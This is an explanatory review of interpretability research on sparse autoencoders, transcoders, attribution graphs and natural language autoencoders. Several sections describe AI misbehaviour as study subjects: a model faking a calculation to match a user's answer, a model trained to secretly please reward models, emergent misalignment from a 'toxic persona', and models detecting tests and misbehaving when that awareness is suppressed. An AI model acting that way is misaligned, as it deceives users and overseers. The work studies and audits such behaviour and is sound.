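A feature could be a poor detector and still be one of the units in which the model computes. If such units exist and SAEs find them, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, only 30% were shared between runs. They saw the same problem in three language models, on two data sets and with several types of SAE.

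Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2023. They found a correlation of 0.72 between typical features from two separately trained models, but their dictionary was much smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the older ReLU type more stable than TopK, even when both had the same number of active features. TopK was popular because it reconstructs activations better, so choosing it can improve the usual measure of quality but make the features less reproducible.

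The differences between runs have at least two possible explanations. The layer may contain more genuine features than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. If each run drew its 131,000 features at random from a larger set, an overlap of 30% would imply a set of about 440,000. The dictionary would then be incomplete, but every feature in it could be genuine. Alternatively, many different sets of directions may fit the activations about equally well, as can happen with NMF when no crop shows a pure concept. The overlap doesn't show which explanation is correct. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

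In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE dictionaries are complete and whether their features are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into simpler ones, as a canonical list of features would require. They showed that the dictionaries are incomplete by combining features from dictionaries of different sizes, a technique they call stitching. To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It often broke a feature of a large dictionary down into a combination of features from a smaller one. For instance, a feature for zebras might be a sum of features for stripes, horses and Africa.

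This result counts more against the hope of a unique list of features than against the features themselves. "Zebra" is a good concept for a person even though simpler concepts can describe it. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and that choice partly determines whether the model seems to represent zebras or stripes. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that larger dictionaries split broad features into more precise versions of an ideal set. Leask and colleagues' results suggest that larger dictionaries also join simple features into compound ones, so a larger dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the model's own units. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for those units by other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

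Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed Archetypal SAE in 2025 for large vision models, to make dictionaries more stable by restricting the directions they can contain. Whether the stable features are also good has to be tested separately. In Fel and colleagues' comparison of older methods, for example, k-means was the most stable but the least accurate.

### Features that disappear when the wording changes

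Even within one dictionary, a feature may respond to a sentence but not to a paraphrase of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, with between 3,072 and 12,288 features. Common features stayed active over 95% of the time. For rare features, the figure depended on k, the number of features that TopK allows to be active at once:

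| k | Rare features that stay active |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

The size of the dictionary hardly mattered. The decline happens because a larger k leaves the features near TopK's cut-off with almost equal scores, so a small change in wording can push one out. Features closest to the cut-off disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. A larger k also made the reconstruction more accurate, so here too the standard measure improved while the features became less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that rare features were about nine percentage points more likely to stay active after extra training to keep features above their closest competitors in paraphrases.

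Some of these disappearances may be legitimate, because a feature can represent a particular wording. The study counts a feature as rare if it is active between 0.5% and 5% of the time and leaves out anything rarer. The features that matter most for the largest dictionaries, such as one for a single London borough, would be far below that range.

### Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

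Another test is whether features seem meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues ran it on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

An SAE can find features with simple descriptions even in a random network, because the network still passes on information about its input. For example, the word "file" produces different activations from other words, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and the description "the word *file*" will predict that feature's activity very well. Bricken and colleagues found many such features in their model with shuffled weights. A high score for predicting activity therefore shows that a feature has a simple description, but not that the model learned the concept. Experiments that change the model's behaviour, such as removing the feature for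 Arabic script, are better evidence of learning, because a random network has no ability to predict Arabic that the removal could impair.

Another test is to keep the trained network and make the dictionary random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines. Huang and colleagues cite it among several studies showing that a good reconstruction can make features look better than they are.

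Any test that searches a large dictionary for the feature that best matches a concept is prone to chance matches. Suppose ten pictures are labelled "striped" or "not striped", and every feature is active on a random half of all pictures. Each feature then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. The chance that at least one feature matches is about 9% in a dictionary of 100 features, but over 99.9% in a dictionary of 10,000. The larger dictionary would appear to contain the concept even though every feature is random.

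### Agreement with human annotations

Several benchmarks test features on concepts that people have already labelled. SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) collects such tests for language models. One of them, according to Smith and colleagues, grew out of work on making a model forget a topic by suppressing features. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses another, Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measures how cleanly the features for different classes can be separated.

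These tests also check for known faults, such as feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for birds might ignore eagles because the dictionary has a separate feature for them. Every example that activates the feature would show a bird, so the label "bird" would look right, but someone using the feature to find birds would miss all the eagles. Smith and colleagues think Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind later used for Gemma Scope 2, substantially reduces this problem.

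Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a similar test for two widely used vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They started with pictures in which people had labelled attributes such as "striped belly", and looked for a small group of features that was active on the same pictures:

1. Record for each feature only whether it is active on each picture.
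2. Choose the feature that best matches the attribute.
3. Set aside the pictures with the attribute that this feature already covers, and choose the feature that best matches those that remain.
4. Continue until another feature no longer improves the match. The group counts as active if any of its members is.

Klotz and colleagues measure the match between features and attributes with the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Suppose four pictures show a striped belly. One feature is active on two of them, and another is active on the other two and on one picture without stripes. Their separate scores are 0.67 and 0.57, but counting a detection when either is active gives 0.89. A test that allowed only one feature per attribute would therefore underrate this dictionary. Klotz and colleagues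 also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size to correct for chance.

A feature that matches an attribute may still be responding to something that accompanies it, such as the background. Klotz and colleagues generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the features for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. If a group of features switches on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, its average response is 0.55. Goyal and colleagues had used the same idea in 2019 to measure a concept's effect on a classifier's output rather than on a dictionary's features.

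Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the edited images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. This suggests that some of the extra matches in large dictionaries come from coincidence or from things that accompany the attribute. By contrast, size hardly mattered in the experiments on paraphrases, but those used a language model and no human labels. Klotz and colleagues also report that, of the measures they compared, only their two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

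Like Network Dissection, such tests can only match features to concepts that someone has labelled. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both concepts and features as sets of examples, and argue that a feature has several meanings only relative to human vocabulary. On this view, a feature that responds to tigers and cars may correspond to a single concept for which people have no word. The warning is reasonable, but if any set of examples counts as a concept, the claim that features are concepts is hard to refute.

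Their mathematics also shows why looking for a single matching feature can fail. In an SAE with ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so one feature can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's classifier, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1) and the plain animals at the other two corners, so no flat boundary separates the striped animals from the plain ones. But if one feature is active when x − y < 1 and another when y − x < 1, both are active together only for tigers and zebras. Zhang and colleagues prove when such combinations can exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. Klotz and colleagues' procedure would miss this combination, because it counts a group as active when any one of its features is.

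### The case for discovering unknown concepts

The main defence of SAEs accepts many of the negative results. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) argues that SAEs have failed at tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting harmful intent or steering towards baseball, for which there are many other methods. An SAE has an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it supplies a long list of candidates to select from.

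Their main example is a method for finding what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Other researchers used SAEs to compare two versions of a language model and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings in historical texts. Another study found that the people whose ratings companies use to train chatbots often preferred toxic answers.

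The argument's best point is that a feature's errors matter less when the feature is used only to suggest a hypothesis. Researchers can then label the headlines for the suggested concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks, without using the feature again. It therefore does little harm if the feature missed half of the relevant headlines. The same fault in a detector or a steering method would directly affect the result.

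This answers AxBench and the main result on harmful intent well. Peng and colleagues add that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on the activations has an inherent advantage. That is true with unlimited training data, but with only a few examples, good features could still make a concept easier to learn. Smith and colleagues had hoped for a similar benefit on unfamiliar prompts, and its absence is evidence about the quality of the features.

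Not all the negative results concern known concepts, however. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested SAEs on finding accidental patterns and faulty labels in data sets, where the researcher doesn't know in advance what is wrong. SAEs seemed promising at first, but simpler methods, such as training a linear probe and reading the texts that activate it most strongly, did about as well. The question-mark feature helped Smith and colleagues find a problem of this kind, but they suspect that they could have found it without an SAE, given more time. The headline study did compare SAEs with alternatives, so SAEs may be better at some kinds of discovery and not at others.

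Peng and colleagues don't discuss how dictionaries differ between training runs. These differences matter less for discovery, since a hypothesis that holds up in the data is useful whichever run suggested it. But another run might suggest different hypotheses, so a concept's absence from the list means little. Someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour also needs to know what is absent, which an incomplete dictionary can't show.

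The results on random networks limit the defence in another way. A researcher who wants to learn about headlines can check the hypothesis against the headlines, so it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the feature. But if the aim is to learn about the model, the researcher has to show by experiment that the model uses the feature, because even a well-described feature could simply reflect patterns in the text. Smith and colleagues likewise found SAEs at least as useful for investigating data sets as models.

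Many intended uses also start with a known concept. Stępień and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to remove a topic from a model or reduce a particular bias already knows what to look for. Their method, ClasSAE, therefore uses class labels while training the dictionary, so that training links each feature to particular classes. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the dictionary of a vision model into a part trained on concepts the user names and a free part for everything else.

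In Ding and colleagues' tests on photographs of faces, the named part reconstructed the face more accurately than it did the background. Their version of a concept embedding model reconstructed both about equally well, which suggests that its concepts also encoded irrelevant details. Both methods again require the labelled examples that SAEs were meant to make unnecessary. Concept-SAE also has to keep information about the named concepts out of the free part, the difficulty Koh and colleagues had foreseen for side channels in concept bottleneck models.

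## Dictionary features in circuit tracing and model audits

Benchmarks such as AxBench test each feature by itself, as a detector or a steering direction. A correct label doesn't show what activated a feature or how the feature affected later computation. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for linking features into a step-by-step account of how a model arrived at a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

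### Transcoders and the replacement model

To trace a feature's influence into later layers, researchers have to account for the MLPs in between. Their neurons are typically polysemantic, and how they respond to one feature depends on the rest of their input. Transcoders, which Gemma Scope 2 also includes, can replace MLPs because they predict an MLP's output using only a few active features.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, this means

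a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, E₃ is the encoder, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature strengths in the first three layers. The columns of D₁₃ are the directions that layer 1's features add to the third MLP's output. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions in all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. This design shortens explanations. On one prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

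Substituting the transcoder's predictions for the outputs of all the MLPs gives a "replacement model". One with 10 million features, built for a small 18-layer language model, chose the same next token as the original for about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's transcoder.

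The substitute disagrees with the original model half of the time, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. They also take fixed values from the original run for some scaling factors and for the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original output for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that both models arrive at the output in the same way.

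### From features to an attribution graph

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the computation. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the corrections. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the value

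A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the change in the target's input for each unit of that strength. This is a directional derivative, as in TCAV, except that the target can be another feature instead of a class score.

Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 3.0 from a Texas feature, which has strength 2 and connects to it with weight 1.5. It also receives 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, −0.4 from other features and 0.7 from an error node. Its total input is 4.5, and if this exceeds its threshold, the feature is active with strength 4.5. The graph explains where all of this input comes from except the 0.7 from the error node.

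Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the arrows into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. They then add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

For example, a path with two arrows weighted 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Removing the nodes with little influence on the output usually leaves about a tenth of the original nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

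### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or inferred Texas first and then recalled its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin also provides a shortcut alongside this two-step route. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had found that features for California and the Lakers contributed to a similar answer, but they had not mapped how such features affect one another.

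Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin" but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with words that were not capitals.

They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap would not have produced that answer if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. Some substitutes that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

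Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes the agreement more convincing. However, their interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and within that range the direct effects match the graph automatically. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Later papers have used the same Dallas example. *ADAG* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues that found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, and tries to automate the grouping and labelling that Anthropic's researchers did by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B. The paper uses a language model to write variations of the Dallas prompt that name other places, to help work out what each feature does.

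### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from impression rather than measurement, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are the successes, and that even these show only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They contribute to later features, but nothing leads into them, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. In one test, Haiku refused a request to write malware that searches for passwords, even though the user had disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusal. The transcoder probably does badly on such text because its training data contained little of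 it. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers often use unusual prompts.

Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended and given three options, it chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model recognised the right year, because that step depends on where the model directs its attention. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may answer a question because its features for not knowing the answer are suppressed.

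Feature splitting makes it hard to generalise from one prompt to the next. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features.

More general tests also gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When the researchers perturbed the original model and the corrected replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, so a graph seems more reliable for a single step than for a long chain.

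### A model trained to have a hidden objective

One reason to trace a computation is that a model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's answer by 5. The researchers confirmed this without using features, by changing the user's answer and seeing Haiku's result change with it. They acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

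They also examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training texts described a fictional Oxford study that found reward models have odd preferences, such as for chocolate in every recipe. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to satisfy some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. It began to satisfy the others too, which suggested that it had learned to please reward models in general.

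Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one that was active on texts about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the labels marking the human's and assistant's turns, it was active in only one of the 100. They conclude that the idea of pleasing reward models had become part of the character the model plays as an assistant.

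They then tested whether this feature and five related ones influence the model's answers:

- The model often added a verse about the poem itself after writing a poem. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of this in one example from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, 42% of the model's continuations told the user to call the emergency services about crimes, and 56% told the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.
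- Asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model said "chocolate". The features contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features.

The last result is the most informative. Researchers had trained the model directly to recommend chocolate and voting, but not to add verses or mention the emergency services. For chocolate, the graph suggests that this training built a separate route to the answer, which the model's behaviour alone would not have shown. Even so, suppressing the features changed the answer to "vegetables".

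The features confirmed an objective that the researchers already knew. The transcoder's training data also included the texts about the fictional study. An outside auditor without those texts might have had a dictionary that lacked these features, since dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts.

### Persona features in emergent misalignment

At OpenAI, researchers used a dictionary to explain a known but puzzling behaviour. Betley and colleagues had discovered that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its features before and after this training:

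1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text of the kind the model first learned from.
2. Run the original and the retrained models on 44 questions likely to bring out malicious answers, and record how much each feature's average activation rises.
3. Take the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steer the original model with each one.
4. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers are incoherent, and check that steering the other way makes the retrained models behave better.
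5. Read the texts that activate these ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

This suggests that the model learns to imitate many characters from its early training text, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character may make the bad advice rewarded in later training more likely, but also bring out the rest of that character's behaviour. Evidence from outside the dictionary supports this explanation. After OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the visible reasoning of some of them described playing a "bad boy persona".

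The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is less impressive because the feature had been selected partly for its increased activation in nine of those misaligned models. More usefully, when training data mixed good and bad examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, although the usual evaluation still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data.

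Wang and colleagues therefore propose using features as an early warning, but they knew which feature to watch only because they had already studied misaligned models. In a partial test without this knowledge, they ranked features using the retraining data instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100 of the 2.1 million, so someone reading that list might have noticed them. Testing their effects would still have required questions that bring out the bad behaviour. The researchers call the case relatively straightforward because the behaviour was known and obvious and the retraining was brief. They say SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they don't report a measured comparison.

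In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. They used existing dictionaries and chose about 30 features per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm or similar behavior. A fifth of these features caused misalignment when amplified. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice.

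They also amplified 50 random features per model from among those whose activation had increased most. These results are for the three models in that comparison:

| Model | Average misalignment, chosen features | Average misalignment, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels were therefore informative, even though most features with a suitable label had little effect. The size of a feature's increase didn't predict how well it steered, and the features that caused the most misalignment were not always good at suppressing it.

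Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the effective features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The texts that best activate a feature may therefore differ from the training data that strengthens it. Vetter and colleagues also cite studies that found similar directions without SAEs, so the explanation doesn't depend entirely on dictionaries.

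### Features in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) uses features to study whether the model detects that it is being tested. During training, the model's outputs had become more likely to mention that a scenario looked like a test, which raised the question of whether it behaved well only because it detected a test.

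Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one, as OpenAI had compared models before and after retraining. On each of four sets of scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior, a feature for fake or suspicious content was among the five whose activation increased most. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also rose on some of the sets. On one set, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase could not come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. Most of the other features with large increases concerned formatting and similar matters. Language models wrote most of the labels, but people relabelled the four features on which the argument depends.

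To test their influence, Anthropic suppressed these four features, six others related to fiction or tests, and four directions found without a dictionary, by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without suppression, the model said it suspected a test in over 80% of 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. With some of them suppressed, the model also misbehaved, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Ten random features reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time without suppression.

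Suppressing a feature for suspicious content could also make a model less alert to wrongdoing in general. But in one transcript, the altered model said that using certain private data broke the rules and then used it anyway, so it had noticed the problem.

The features explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 answers from the early version and checked whether the features could predict which were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

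In this case, the model's words had raised the suspicion before anyone examined its features. The dictionary showed that related concepts had also become more active on the prompts themselves, and it provided directions for testing their influence. But using the differences between prompts gave similar results without a dictionary. A third method, which exaggerates the differences between two models' next-word scores, also made the model mention tests more often. Anthropic concludes that evaluations need to be more realistic and recommends examining a model's internals as a standard part of testing before release.

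According to the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found isolated cases in which the model deceived by omission, and monitored features as part of the follow-up. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tried features alongside attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

In April 2026, Anthropic also used features to search for problems in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online digest of the system card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those with activations in the top 1% for features related to concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same digest, lists further features,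 including ones for avoiding suspicion and for guilt over wrongdoing.

This use can reveal a problem before anyone suspects it, and a wrong label does limited harm because a reviewer can read the transcript. A threshold at the top 1% flags some transcripts whether or not anything is wrong, so the filtering matters. Behaviour that activates none of the monitored features will go unnoticed unless other tests catch it.

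These reports also use tools other than dictionaries. Anthropic used emotion probes on Mythos Preview while asking the model about its circumstances. Researchers can name emotions in advance, and in earlier comparisons linear probes had often done better than dictionary features for such concepts. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

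## Natural language autoencoders and native neurons: explanations without a sparse dictionary

Someone who trains a sparse dictionary still has to work out what each feature means, and will struggle to find a concept that has no feature of its own. In 2026, researchers at two companies tried to explain networks without a sparse dictionary. Anthropic trained language models to describe activations in English. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, argued that a network's own neurons are already readable, more so than most of the field had assumed.

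### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the first approach in May. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation into a code and rebuilds it, but the code is a short text instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

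- The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation h inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation, but not h, and outputs an estimate ĥ.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it affects the error only through the words it picks. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that give smaller errors more likely.

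The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so both copies were first trained on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these by reading snippets of text and describing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training on the summaries gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says the penalty is meant to prevent texts that the reconstructor can exploit but a person can't understand. The summaries introduce biases into the explanations, which Fraser-Taliente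 and colleagues say they did not study carefully.

### Tests with known answers

The training doesn't reward explanations for being informative. To test whether they become informative anyway, the researchers used five kinds of task in which they could anticipate what an activation would contain. For each of three Claude models, scores on all five rose as the FVE rose, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

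A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks show that NLAs improve during training but not that they reveal anything hidden. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder kind of test, which checks whether NLAs can reveal facts that the open model Qwen3-8B can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. To check that a fact is hidden, the researchers also ask the model for it directly, in 32 different wordings.

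Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer encoded information in its exact choice of words. If it did, rewording the explanation should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The explanations mostly agreed with sparse autoencoder features, but they became less well written during training and made many false claims about the text the model had read.

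### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

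This led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They later found such examples in the training data. This is probably the most convincing of the case studies, because the NLA suggested a cause that nobody had thought to ask about, and the researchers could confirm it without the NLA.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active on the question.

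The reconstructor also lets researchers steer a model by editing text. In a toy experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is better evidence than an earlier example because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. In the earlier example, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation made a poem end in "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. The behaviour in the reward experiment was fragile too, and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

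The largest study examined whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding (where the model never voiced a suspicion), 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had opted in.

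No one can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate moved in the expected direction. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several differences were within the noise. But in a blackmail scenario, the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected the suspicion, and even explanations for tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it. The researchers recommend using the rate only to compare evaluations or conditions.

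### The auditing benchmark

The researchers then gave NLAs to an automated auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had it investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditor had to find the cause of the odd behaviour, not just symptoms such as chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

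An SAE trained on the same general data did not help, because its features showed individual preferences but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. In earlier work, an SAE had helped only when its training data included the texts about the fictional Oxford study. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the study even though its training data did not include those texts.

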